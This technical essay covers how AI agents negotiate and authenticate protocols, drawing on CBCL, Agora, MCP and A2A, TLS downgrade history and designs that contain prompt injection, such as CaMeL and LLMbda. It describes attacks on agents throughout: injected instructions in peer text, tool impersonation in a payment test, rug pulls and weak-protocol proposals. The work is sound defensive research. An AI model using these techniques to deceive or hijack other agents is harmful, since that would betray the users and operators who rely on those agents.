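A dialect is a set of abbreviations for messages that agents could already send. The "track-shipment" template produces a shipment request, but the tracking service must already be able to interpret that request and look up a package. This makes a dialect much safer than an Agora routine, which can be any program a model writes, but also much less useful. Agents still need another way to do the hardest part of learning a protocol, which is connecting its messages to real actions.

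### The three safety rules

CBCL does not allow recursive templates, which refer to themselves directly or through other templates. O'Connor tested a definition that replaced a term with two nested copies of itself, which would grow without end if a program kept expanding it. He also tested two terms that were each defined as the other. CBCL rejected both before installation.

Every dialect must declare its resource limits in advance, and they cannot exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and one second of checking. The software enforces the limits again whenever it expands a message. In O'Connor's tests, it stopped a message with too many levels and a template that produced too much text. The receiver also learns the most resources a dialect could use before accepting it, and can refuse one that would use too many.

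A dialect cannot change the meaning of "tell", "ask" or any other core message type. The software rejected a dialect that would have redefined "tell" as a command to delete a database table. Without this rule, a peer could change how an agent handles messages from everyone else.

The checks took at most a few microseconds on an Apple M4 computer, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model. O'Connor also wrote five dialects, with 37 message types in total, for uses such as farming, email and transfers of digital assets, and all five passed. But he had designed the rules to stop the hostile definitions he tested. The paper describes no outside attempt to break CBCL and no test in which the agents were language models.

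### Why new dialects do not make the language harder to check

A program that must accept strings from either of two simple languages can have a harder task than one that accepts only one of them. For example, a machine with a stack can recognise, without guessing, strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. It can also do this for strings of a's followed by twice as many b's, such as aabbbb. It cannot do this if it must accept either kind, because when it reaches the first b, the input so far does not determine whether to match each a with one b or two.

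A label at the start solves the problem. If every string of the first kind began with 1 and every string of the second kind with 2, the first character would determine which pattern the machine should match. CBCL's label is the word "lang" followed by the name of the dialect. The parser reads "lang logistics" before it reaches "track-shipment", so it can select the definitions that apply.

The core language is deterministic context-free, and adding one dialect with a new name and a finite number of message types keeps it in that class. By induction, adding any finite number of such dialects does too. This argument requires every dialect to have a different name, so the agent rejects any definition that has the name of an installed dialect but a different hash.

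The label keeps the parser simple. The ban on recursion and the resource limits are not part of this argument, because they ensure that expansion, which happens after the parser has read a message, eventually stops.

### What the Lean proofs cover

O'Connor wrote the argument in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proofs comprise 176 theorems in about 5,400 lines, with no unproved steps. They establish that:

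- the parser always stops, accepts every message that the grammar allows, and rejects everything else
- the checks for recursion find every cycle and raise no false alarms
- expansion always ends, either with a result or because it has reached its limit
- a dialect that passes the checks does not redefine a core message
- installing a new dialect with a unique name keeps the language deterministic context-free

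This is far stronger evidence than testing alone could provide, but it applies only to the Lean model of CBCL and a parser that O'Connor extracted from it. Developers would normally use a separate Rust program of about 11,000 lines. O'Connor compared its parser with the extracted one on test inputs and ran automated tests that feed the Rust code unusual data, but these tests could miss a difference between the two. He also accepts that programs may differ in details such as how they handle Unicode, the standard for encoding text.

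### Meaning, tools and plain language

CBCL checks the form of a message but not its meaning. A dialect could pass all three rules even if its "cancel-order" template places an order. Its worked examples would not expose the problem, because the dialect's author writes both the template and the examples. O'Connor suggests treating an agent's installation of a dialect as a public commitment to the dialect's stated meaning, so that others can hold the agent to account if it acts differently. That may help assign blame afterwards, but it does not prevent the harm.

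Dialects can also spread from agent to agent. In a simulation of 100 agents, each in contact with all the others, a new dialect reached everyone in about three rounds. Each receiver checks the dialect against the rules for itself, but a misleading dialect that passes would spread as fast as an honest one. CBCL has no system for curating dialects, and whoever deploys it has to distribute and withdraw the signing keys.

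The guarantees also don't cover what happens after parsing. O'Connor acknowledges that weird machines could still arise in the tools an agent uses, but he is less consistent when he compares CBCL with MCP. He puts MCP in the unrestricted class because its tools may run arbitrary code, although its messages are in JSON. He rates CBCL better by counting only its parser and templates. An agent that received CBCL messages and used the same tools would have the same problem.

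A valid CBCL message can contain plain language. One of O'Connor's examples tells Bob, in an ordinary English sentence, when a meeting is. The parser treats the sentence as text and never executes it. But if Bob is a language model, it reads the sentence, so such text could carry a prompt injection. O'Connor cites a computer worm that succeeded in 64.5% of attacks on the agent framework OpenClaw because models could not distinguish their owner's instructions from other text. He argues that CBCL addresses this cause by marking where each part of a message comes from. That would help only if other software enforced the distinction or the model reliably applied it, and he did not test CBCL against the worm.

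The limits on templates also mean that some work has to be done in ordinary code, which the proofs do not cover. A CBCL template cannot add up the items on an invoice, compute a checksum from other fields, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation, and business agents routinely need to do such things.

*CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) proposes a design that covers more of this work. In CoordX, several parties share a record of signed entries. A short document called a type, identified by its hash, defines which entries count and what they mean. The fields of each entry form a regular language. Unlike CBCL's templates, the rules in a type can do arithmetic and look back at earlier entries, so they could add up an invoice. The number of steps in each loop is fixed before the loop starts, so the calculation always ends.

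One example is a document that several people must approve in order. The rules reject an approval from anyone except the next person on the list. Every party can run the rules on the same entries and get the same answer. In CBCL, that check would have to be in each agent's own code.

The drawback of the extra power is that a calculation certain to end can still take an impractically long time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues leave each party to refuse types that need too much computation. Each party must also decide whether a type's rules are acceptable. An agent that accepts a hostile peer's type because it misunderstood it would then correctly apply rules it should have rejected. Hyland-Wood and colleagues support their claims with short written arguments, not machine-checked proofs.

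Neither design can check the plain-language specifications that Agora agents exchange. No grammar separates a safe protocol document from a harmful one, and much of the value of writing protocols in plain language comes from freedoms that CBCL removes. *Contemporary Agent Technology* argues that natural language can convey nuance, context and social cues that a formal agent language cannot encode. An agent that accepted only CBCL dialects could not learn from a service's ordinary documentation or from most existing internet standards.

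Agents could combine the two approaches by negotiating in plain language and then writing the agreed messages as a CBCL dialect. They could check the dialect before using it, and a simple parser would then handle everyday traffic. A model would still have to read the peer's side of the negotiation and judge whether the dialect meant what the agents had agreed.

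## The case for authenticating protocols and refusing weak ones

CBCL's rules limit what a dialect can contain, but an agent cannot use them to determine who wrote the dialect or whether its author has since replaced it. Under another approach, an agent would accept a protocol specification only from a source it can identify, keep using the exact version it approved, and refuse any protocol weaker than a minimum set by the agent's owner. This approach also works for plain-language documents, which no grammar can check.

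Authenticating protocols and refusing weak ones are ideas from ordinary internet security that several researchers have adapted to agents. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that two agents prove their identities to each other before either reads any content. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, describe a negotiation in which agents sign the messages stating which versions they support. Neither paper tests its design against an attacker, so the best evidence for these rules is the history of older protocols.

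### What a matching hash proves

When a downloaded protocol document matches the hash in an Agora message, the receiver knows that it has the file the sender named. A company that stores the file cannot replace it without the receiver noticing, and two agents with the same hash can expect to have the same text.

A matching hash shows nothing about the author, because anyone can write a document and compute its hash. It also does not show that the document is current. If the author corrects a serious mistake, the corrected document gets a new hash, but the faulty one will always match its old hash. A match does not show that the document is safe either, since harmful files also have valid hashes.

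### Agora's use of SHA-1

Even the narrow guarantee fails if someone can produce a collision, a pair of different files with the same hash. The 2024 specification by Marro and colleagues uses SHA-1, a 1995 hash function for which cryptographers had already produced collisions.

In 2005, three Chinese cryptographers showed that finding a SHA-1 collision should take far less work than SHA-1's designers had intended. In 2017, researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google used about nine quintillion SHA-1 computations to produce two different PDF files with the same hash. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a more flexible attack, which lets the attacker choose different opening text for each file. They paid about $75,000 for computing time and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000. The US standards agency NIST advises everyone who relies on SHA-1 for security to move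 to newer functions, and plans to end its own approval of SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

These attacks require the attacker to prepare both files, so they cannot produce a second document to match one that an honest person wrote. SHA-1 therefore still gives reasonable protection to an existing internet standard, for example. Agora, however, lets any peer write a document. When the author may be hostile, a matching SHA-1 hash is not firm evidence that an agent has the same text that someone else reviewed.

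This is probably not the most pressing risk, because a peer that writes the specification has simpler ways to cause trouble, such as leaving out an important limit. But the weakness is easy to remove by switching to a newer hash function such as SHA-256, which NIST recommends and which can be computed in any programming language.

There is no clear public sign that Agora has stopped using SHA-1. The page for its Python library, *agora protocol*, does not name the hash function that the software uses for protocol documents. The page gives a SHA-256 hash for the library's installation files, so a developer can check the library with a stronger function than the one in the 2024 specification. If Agora does switch, agents will also have to stop accepting SHA-1 at some point, because otherwise a peer could continue to use it.

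### Identifying the source

A digital signature connects a document to a key, and the key can connect the document to a person or organisation. ANP agents already sign their requests. A2A 1.0 also supports signing agent cards, the files in which agents describe their skills.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A, a receiver checks a card by first putting it into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing. This is necessary because a signature covers the exact characters, and two programs can write the same JSON data differently. The receiver then fetches the signer's public key from a web address and checks the signature. The A2A software kits include functions for signing and checking, but developers have to connect them to their own programs.

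Developers also have to decide which keys to trust. A stranger can create a key, publish it at an address they control, and sign a card that passes the signature check. The signature proves only that whoever controls the key approved the card. An agent needs other evidence, such as a list of known companies, to decide whether to trust the signer.

Budzyn and colleagues, who work for the telecommunications company Orange, add two measures. One is mutual TLS, a form of the encryption behind HTTPS in which both sides prove their identity. With ordinary TLS, usually only the server does so, and the client then identifies itself with a password or token that someone could steal. The other is a short-lived credential that lets an agent do one task. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that authentication cannot show whether a message fits the task its sender is supposed to perform. They suggest that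 agents also supply cryptographic proofs that their messages follow a stated policy, but accept that a malicious message that follows the policy would still produce a valid proof.

Requiring a known source also means that every author needs a reputation. This makes it much harder for agents to use protocols written by agents they have never met, which is one of Agora's attractions. A partial solution is to identify a reviewer instead of the author. A company or standards group could examine a protocol document and sign its hash, and other agents could then use the document no matter who wrote it. They would have to trust the reviewer's judgement, but someone would have read the text with security in mind.

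### Changes made after approval

An author who behaves well at first may not continue to. In a "rug pull", an attacker offers a useful agent or tool, waits until people approve and depend on it, and then changes what it does. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* identifies this as a serious threat for MCP and A2A, because agents discover tools and other agents as they work and may not repeat their initial checks.

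Budzyn and colleagues recommend that developers fix each dependency to a specific version or hash, a practice called pinning, and approve a newer version only after checking it. Agora makes this easy for protocol documents because changing a document changes its hash. A document that depends on another refers to it by hash, so the pin covers both. By contrast, an MCP server can change a tool's description without changing the tool's name.

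But pinning covers only the protocol's text. If Bob's weather service starts returning false forecasts in the agreed format, the protocol document is unchanged, so its hash still matches. Budzyn and colleagues also propose continuous monitoring, with a dedicated service that scores each agent's behaviour.

Pinning also preserves mistakes, because an agent pinned to a document with a known security flaw keeps the flaw until the agent's owner approves a replacement. Automatic updates would deliver the correction sooner, but would deliver a malicious change just as quickly. Asking a person to approve each update is safer only if the person reads it, and Budzyn and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve all of them.

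### How attackers weakened negotiations between honest computers

Most software supports more than one version of a protocol, so two programs that connect must first agree on one. In a downgrade attack, an attacker makes them settle on a weaker version or option than they could have used. The best-documented cases involve SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that encrypt web traffic, and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

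In SSL 2.0, a browser sent the server a list of the encryption methods it supported. Nothing protected the list, so an attacker on the network could delete the strong methods and leave only weak ones. SSL 3.0 fixed this in 1996 by having each side end the opening exchange, or handshake, with a checksum of all the handshake messages it had seen, computed with the new secret key. If someone had changed the list, the checksums did not match.

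An attacker could still try to make both sides use SSL 2.0, which had no such checksum. The designers of SSL 3.0 anticipated this, so a browser that supported 3.0 but had to use 2.0 placed a marker inside the data it encrypted for the server. A server that also supported 3.0 would recognise the marker and end the connection. The lasting solution was to remove SSL 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force prohibited in 2011.

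In 2014, three Google researchers described POODLE, an attack that interrupted connections until a browser fell back to SSL 3.0, which had a flaw that exposed small pieces of encrypted data, such as login cookies. The attack was possible because browsers retried failed connections with older versions, a workaround for servers that failed when offered a version they did not recognise. Each retry was a separate handshake, so the final checksum covered only the latest offer. The server could not detect that the browser had first offered a newer version, and the browser could not detect whether an old server or an attacker had caused the failure.

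To fix this, browsers add a signal when they retry with an older version, and a server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection. Browser makers also removed SSL 3.0, and the Internet Engineering Task Force prohibited it in 2015. Browsers had retried automatically to tolerate faulty servers, much like the tolerance that Thomson and Schinazi criticise.

The FREAK attack (2015) exploited weak "export" keys, which dated from 1990s US rules limiting the strength of encryption in products for foreign customers. Many servers still supported these keys 15 years later. An attacker could change a browser's normal request into a request for an export key. The server signed the weak key, but the signature did not cover the encryption method the two sides had chosen, and a bug made some browsers accept an export key they had not requested. The final checksum should have revealed the change,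 but it depended on the secret that the weak key protected, so an attacker who broke the key could forge the checksum. Developers fixed the browsers and removed export keys from servers.

The Logjam attack of 2015 exploited a similar problem in Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two computers agree on a secret over a public channel. The browsers had no bug this time. The server's signature again did not cover the choice of method, and a message with weak export numbers had the same form as one with strong numbers. After about a week of calculation on one set of numbers, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used that set. Server operators removed the export option, and browser makers set a minimum size for the numbers their browsers would accept.

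In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found an attack, called Terrapin, that can weaken an SSH connection without either side noticing. At the start of the encrypted connection, one side can send a list of optional features, including the signature methods it accepts. SSH authenticated only parts of the handshake and did not restart its message counter when encryption began, so with some encryption methods an attacker on the network could remove this list. The connection remained encrypted but could lose some protections, such as a defence against guessing what a user types from the timing of the keystrokes. More than 70% of SSH servers supported an affected method.

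The fix restarts the counter, and it ends the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the handshake. It works only when both computers use it.

### How TLS 1.3 protects the choice

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, ties the result of the negotiation to the keys themselves. A typical connection proceeds as follows:

1. The browser lists the versions and methods it supports and sends its half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange.
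2. The server chooses from the list and sends its own half.
3. Both sides compute a shared secret. They then derive their encryption keys from this secret and from a hash of the messages they have exchanged so far.
4. The server signs a hash of the whole handshake up to that point, including the browser's original list and its own choice.
5. Each side sends a checksum of the handshake, computed with the new keys.

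In simplified form, the third step is:

key = F(shared secret, hash(browser's message, server's message))

where F is a function whose output changes unpredictably when either input changes. Suppose an attacker deletes one method from the browser's list. The browser hashes the list it sent, and the server hashes the shorter list it received. They get different hashes and therefore different keys, and neither can read what the other sends next. The signature in the fourth step corrects the omission behind FREAK and Logjam, since it covers the choice as well as the key.

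This works only if both sides use TLS 1.3, so the designers included a marker for older versions. When a server that supports 1.3 receives an offer that goes no higher than 1.2, it puts a fixed value in the last eight bytes of a random number it sends. A browser that supports 1.3 detects from this value that someone has changed its offer and ends the connection. An attacker can't normally remove the marker, because the server signs the random number. The marker gives no protection with an older TLS 1.2 key exchange method in which the server signs nothing.

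TLS 1.3 also drops many weak options, including export keys, several ciphers with known problems, and that older method of key exchange. An attacker can't steer two programs towards an option that neither has. WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, goes further by having only one set of algorithms, so there is nothing to negotiate. But if one of those algorithms fails, everyone has to replace the software. Budzyn and colleagues prefer to keep some choice, because newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers are less well tested. Researchers broke two of the candidates, SIKE and Rainbow, late in NIST's selection process.

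Agents could protect their own negotiations in a similar way. In Huang and colleagues' design, the request and reply that open a session are both signed, and each states the sender's version and security settings. An Agora hash covers only the final document, not the other protocols the agents considered or their reasons for rejecting them. HTTPS stops an outsider from altering negotiation messages in transit, so this omission matters mainly when messages pass through a relay that can decrypt them, or when an owner later wants to know how two agents arrived at a poor protocol.

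### When the peer itself proposes a weak protocol

In all five attacks, a third party interfered between two honest computers that both wanted the stronger option. A hostile peer can instead claim to support only an old version, or write a weak specification and propose it. Every signature would be valid, and both sides would have identical records of the negotiation. The agent cannot distinguish a hostile peer that pretends to have old software from an honest peer that really has it.

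The remedy is for the receiver to set its own minimum and apply it regardless of what the peer claims. Browser makers did this in response to the Logjam attack, setting a minimum size for the primes used in Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The browser then rejects smaller primes whether they come from an attacker, a badly configured server or a dishonest one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this idea with an invented example. An agent that handles legal documents needs a confidential contract translated into French and finds four translation agents. It excludes the cheapest for insufficient security and eventually chooses a government-certified service. But it also ranks the candidates by cost, speed and reputation, and one with only "basic security" stays on the shortlist. An agent should apply a minimum security standard before ranking candidates, because otherwise a low price could make up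 for poor security.

Setting a minimum standard is harder for negotiated protocols than for TLS. TLS versions form a sequence, and experts broadly agree which are too old. Two weather protocols written by different agents have no such order, so an owner would instead need a list of requirements. For example, a protocol document might have to come from an approved source, give a maximum length for every field, and state what happens when a request is invalid. Alice and Bob's weather protocol would fail the last two requirements. A person or program would also have to check each document against the list, and a deliberately misleading document could fool a model doing this check.

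A strict minimum also excludes honest peers. Browser makers waited until 2020 to disable TLS 1.0 by default, 21 years after its publication, partly because some websites still needed it. Agents may be able to drop weak protocols sooner, since two agents can negotiate a better one within minutes. An agent could also set its minimum by task, accepting almost any format for a weather forecast but very few for a payment.

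### Old documents and the return to plain language

Protocol documents in Agora don't expire. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* points out that agents may accept the hashes of earlier documents and that no central body can withdraw a document. In the demonstration with 100 agents, similar protocols sometimes emerged separately, and the sender chose which one to use. A sender could therefore choose an old document with a known fault over its replacement. The receiver can reject the request only if it knows about the fault.

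Software distributors have faced the same problem. The Update Framework, a design that many of them use, adds a version number and an expiry date to the signed information about each update. A computer refuses any version lower than one it has already seen and treats expired information as suspect. A database of protocol documents could similarly publish a signed, dated list of the documents it still recommends. An agent acting alone could set a date to review each approval.

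Agora also falls back to plain language when a routine fails. *Beyond Message Passing* explains that Agora relies on the underlying connection for security, including TLS and access tokens, so the messages are still encrypted. However, the agent loses the strict check that a routine can make on each field.

POODLE shows the risk of this arrangement, because the browsers responded to every failure by accepting a weaker protocol. An agent could set a minimum, as the corrected browsers did, and treat plain language as a separate protocol that meets the minimum for some tasks but not others. It might continue in English if a routine for weather forecasts failed, but it would stop and tell its owner if a payment routine failed. Marro and colleagues leave such decisions to each agent, so a developer could add this rule without changing Agora.

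### Version negotiation in MCP and A2A

MCP and A2A have fixed message formats, but both have several versions. MCP names its versions by date, and the Model Context Protocol website gives 28 July 2026 as the current one. Earlier versions began with a handshake in which the two sides agreed on a version. The current one has no handshake. Instead, the client (the program that calls a tool) states the protocol version it is using in every request. Similarly, A2A version 1.0 states the version in a header, a labelled line sent with each request.

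| | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the request gives no version | A server that supports only the new rules rejects it | The server treats it as version 0.3 |
| If the server does not support the version | It returns an error with a list of the versions it supports | It returns an error |
| How an older version remains available | A client can support both the old and new rules and switch to the old ones | A server can offer a second interface for version 0.3 |

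According to the Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client that supports both the new rules and the older handshake tries the new rules first. If the server returns an error that only a new server would send, the client stays with the new rules and picks a version from the server's list. If it gets any other error, or in some cases no answer, it treats the server as old and switches to the handshake. It may also switch to an older way of carrying messages that MCP's maintainers have deprecated and plan to remove.

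This fallback resembles the way browsers retried connections before the POODLE attack, although its rules are stricter about which errors justify returning to an older version. TLS protects MCP messages sent over HTTPS, so an outsider cannot easily forge an error, but the server itself can still claim to support only an older version.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* notes that MCP originally had no authentication, so an agent that went back to an early enough version could lose an important protection, though older versions are not necessarily dangerous. Developers can choose to set an effective minimum, because the rules allow a client to support only the new versions and show the user an error when a server is too old. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* page, MCP's PHP software uses the July 2026 version when it can but falls back to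 the November 2025 version when it connects to an older server. A program can check which version is in use after it connects and could refuse to continue if that version is too old.

In A2A, the server has more control over the minimum version. The Agentic AI Foundation advises operators who want to serve older clients to add an interface for version 0.3 and turn on a compatibility setting. An operator who does neither will serve only version 1.0. But some software supports both versions by default. For example, *adk-server 0.8.4*, the server code in the agent-building kit ADK-Rust, accepts versions 0.3 and 1.0 and rejects all others. Because a missing version header means 0.3, a client of such a server can get the older version by omitting the header.

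An MCP feature must be deprecated for at least 12 months before removal, or at least 90 days in urgent cases. Agora has no equivalent because nobody is in charge of all its documents.

### A comparison of MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, a February 2026 study by researchers at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compares the four systems in more detail. It lists 12 possible weaknesses. Four arise when an agent or tool joins a network, four when it operates, and four when someone updates it. The 12 include weak identity checks, permissions that last too long, and no protection against reverting to older versions.

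For each weakness, the researchers gave each system a score from 1 to 3 for how likely an attack was and another for how much harm it could do. They then multiplied the two scores, and a product of 1 or 2 meant low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. For example, a likely attack (3) with moderate effects (2) counted as high risk.

ANP did best overall, mainly because its agents have cryptographic identities. A2A ranked in the middle. MCP and Agora had high overall risk both in operation and during updates. The researchers criticised how both handle rollbacks to older versions, because MCP did not require developers to pin versions or sign software, and Agora agents may accept outdated documents. ANP gives agents version information but does not require them to use it.

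These ratings are expert judgements based on specifications, not measurements of attacks, and other experts could reasonably score the protocols differently. Some details have also changed since. The researchers marked A2A down for unsigned agent cards, but version 1.0, released the following month, includes signature verification, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*.

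The study also warns about agents that combine several of these systems, since each has different rules for identity and trust. If an agent offers the same service through two protocols, that service is only as secure as the weaker one. The owner's minimum security requirements would therefore have to apply to every protocol peers can use to reach the service.

The study claims that Agora does not enforce the integrity of protocol documents, so manipulated documents can enter a negotiation. This appears to contradict the Agora paper, in which Marro and colleagues write that the receiver checks the hash. Both are partly right, because the demonstrations included the check but the formal steps in the appendix omit it. Agora also does not require authors to sign their protocol documents.

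However, the study's claim that someone can change the details of a negotiation without detection is too strong. HTTPS would normally reveal a change by an outsider. If agents check hashes, an attacker cannot replace a document with a false "update" under the same hash without exploiting the weakness in SHA-1, and would otherwise have to persuade agents to adopt a new document.

### The payment test

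The researchers also ran an experiment on MCP alone. An assistant had to authorise a payment through an approved provider's tool. In most conditions, a second server offered a tool with the same name, and the assistant's software had to choose which one to call. MCP did not require proof that a tool belonged to a particular provider. The researchers counted how often the software called the wrong tool in 100 trials.

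| How the software chose | Condition | Wrong provider, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First tool in a fixed list | Approved provider listed first | 0 |
| First tool in a fixed list | Attacker listed first | 100 |
| First tool in a directory | File names favoured the approved provider | 0 |
| First tool in a directory | File names favoured the attacker | 100 |
| Best match with the task | Approved provider's description looked more trustworthy | 0 |
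| Best match with the task | Attacker's description looked more trustworthy | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Identical descriptions | 52 |

The results follow almost directly from the rules. Software that always picks the first tool will pick the attacker's if it comes first, and a random choice between two identical tools should be wrong about half the time. The experiment therefore does not measure how often such attacks would succeed in practice, where an assistant may have other safeguards. But none of these ordinary rules protects the user, since each relies on something the attacker may be able to influence.

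The researchers propose including the provider in a tool's identity and confirming that identity with a cryptographic signature. An assistant could then look for a particular company's payment tool and ignore others with the same name. This is the study's clearest case for authentication, because the user had already decided whom to trust and the software had no reliable way to act on that decision. When an agent meets an unfamiliar peer, it has no such decision to rely on.

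### A harmful file from a trusted company

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, including computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. There was no attacker, and the file came from CrowdStrike through its normal update channel, so a check on the source would have found nothing wrong.

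CrowdStrike later explained that the definition for this type of file had 21 input fields, but the Falcon program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. The new file required a particular value there, so the program tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because the program ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it. CrowdStrike had tested the file with a checking program before release, but that program assumed there would be 21 values.

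Customers could choose to run an older release of Falcon as a precaution against this kind of problem, but that setting applied to the main program and not to these configuration files. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the affected computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Agents that turn specifications into code could run into the same kind of mismatch. A protocol document from an honest and well-known company might define a field that the receiver's routine does not handle, and the error might appear only when a message first uses that field. A signature would not reveal the error, and pinning the document would keep it in place. CrowdStrike instead changed its program to check how many values it has before reading one. It also now sends new files to a small group of computers first and gives customers more control over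 when they receive them. An agent's owner could similarly try a new protocol document on a few unimportant exchanges first, even when it comes from a trusted source.

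## The case for limiting what a deceived agent can do

An agent can check a specification's grammar and source and still accept a harmful one. Supporters of containment therefore assume that some hostile text will get through, and try to limit the damage it can do. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Programmers can keep instructions and data apart in a database because the engine handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text, without distinguishing between the two.

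He recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, because a model that enforced them could itself be deceived. He also endorses the principle that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While Alice's agent reads Bob's protocol document, for example, it should have no more power over Alice's customers than Bob has. But the agent also has to look up bookings and warn customers about rain. To let it read Bob's document and still do that work, a developer can convert Bob's text into fixed fields, track which data came from Bob, and run the code written from his document in a sandbox.

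### Converting a peer's text into fixed fields

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, put a converter between two agents. Each kind of task has a closed list of fields. Some fields allow only certain values, such as "standard", "deluxe" or "suite" for a hotel room, and others take a number, a date or a range of dates. No field holds a general message. The converter works in three stages:

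1. A model reads the peer's message and fills in the fields.
2. An ordinary program removes any field that is not on the list and any value that has the wrong type or is out of range.
3. The program replaces names it cannot check, such as the names of hotels, with labels such as "hotel_1". It puts the real names back when the agent replies.

A hostile message may deceive the first-stage model, but it can change only which of the permitted values that model outputs. The main agent never reads the peer's message.

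Alice's converter would accept a date, a temperature, a precipitation figure and one of four words for the weather. A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so the weather word gives Bob 2 bits of influence over Alice's agent. A whole-number temperature between −40 and 50 gives him about 6.5. These bits are enough to make a forecast wrong but far too few to spell out an instruction.

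Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the converter on 864 attacks from ConVerse, a benchmark in which an assistant arranges travel, housing or insurance with an outside agent. The outside agent tries to obtain private data or to steer the assistant's decisions. They also added a second filter that makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it, for example by reducing a home address to a region. The results for travel planning with OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

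| Protection | Successful attempts to steer the assistant | Successful attempts to get private data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| Data filter only | 30.8% | 29.3% |
| Converter only | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Both | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. The assistants mostly did their tasks as well as before or better, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro covered slightly fewer of the required steps. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the results may not show what an attacker who had studied the converter could achieve.

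A protocol document is harder to convert than a forecast, because its purpose is to introduce fields the agent does not yet have. If the converter replaced each unfamiliar name with "field_1" or "field_2", Alice's agent could not tell temperature from rainfall. If it kept the names, Bob could again write text that the main model reads. Converters therefore work better for the messages that follow an agreement than for the document itself.

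Some narrower designs could still help with documents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets an isolated model pass on only restricted types of data, such as whole numbers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) allows free text only if the user approves it. In *L3M*, a system from Amazon for running agents, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an isolated model that may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Alice's agent could ask such a model whether Bob's document sets a maximum length for every field. A hostile document could still cause a wrong answer, but only that answer would reach the main agent.

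### Tracking where each value came from

Another approach lets a peer's data into the system but labels it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. In the weather example, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. Alice's owner asks the agent to warn customers who have booked tours on rainy days. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that looks up the bookings, gets the forecasts and emails the affected customers.
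2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs a rainfall figure from Bob's reply, it gives the reply to the second model.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before sending an email, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require every address to come from Alice's booking records.

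If Bob's reply contains an order to email the customer list to a stranger, the order has no effect, because the program existed before the reply arrived and the model that reads the reply cannot send email.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also doesn't track labels in the code that restarts failed programs, so repeated restarts can reveal a secret bit by bit. Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language that tracks labels everywhere, including in retries and in code that a model writes while the agent runs.

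A proof in Lean shows that every LLMbda program has a property called noninterference. Suppose Alice's agent runs twice with the same request and bookings but different text from Bob. Noninterference guarantees that any result labeled "trusted" is the same both times. Bob's text can affect only results labeled "untrusted", which sensitive tools can reject. The theorem also protects secrets, because changing a secret cannot change a result labeled "public".

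Models answer partly at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results. It also allows one exception, which is that untrusted text may affect whether a program finishes. The size of this exception has a limit:

distance between the two sets of probabilities ≤ (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the chances that each run never finishes. If they are 10% and 20%, the distance is at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both runs always finish, the distance is zero.

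Strict noninterference would also stop Alice's agent from doing its job, because whether it should send a rain warning depends on Bob's forecast. LLMbda therefore has an "endorse" command that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value does not weaken the protection of secrets. Alice's program could endorse any of the four weather words but refuse to endorse a sentence.

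Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against an LLMbda agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the system would have blocked these attacks, but it would also have blocked honest payment requests. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed tools that the agent's plan would never use, so separating the two models was generally enough to stop it.

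Learning a protocol resembles the task that failed, because the agent is supposed to do what an outside document describes. LLMbda can still limit the effects. If a model writes code after reading untrusted text, LLMbda labels everything the code computes as untrusted. Alice could run a routine based on Bob's document, but its output could not trigger a sensitive action until her program endorsed it.

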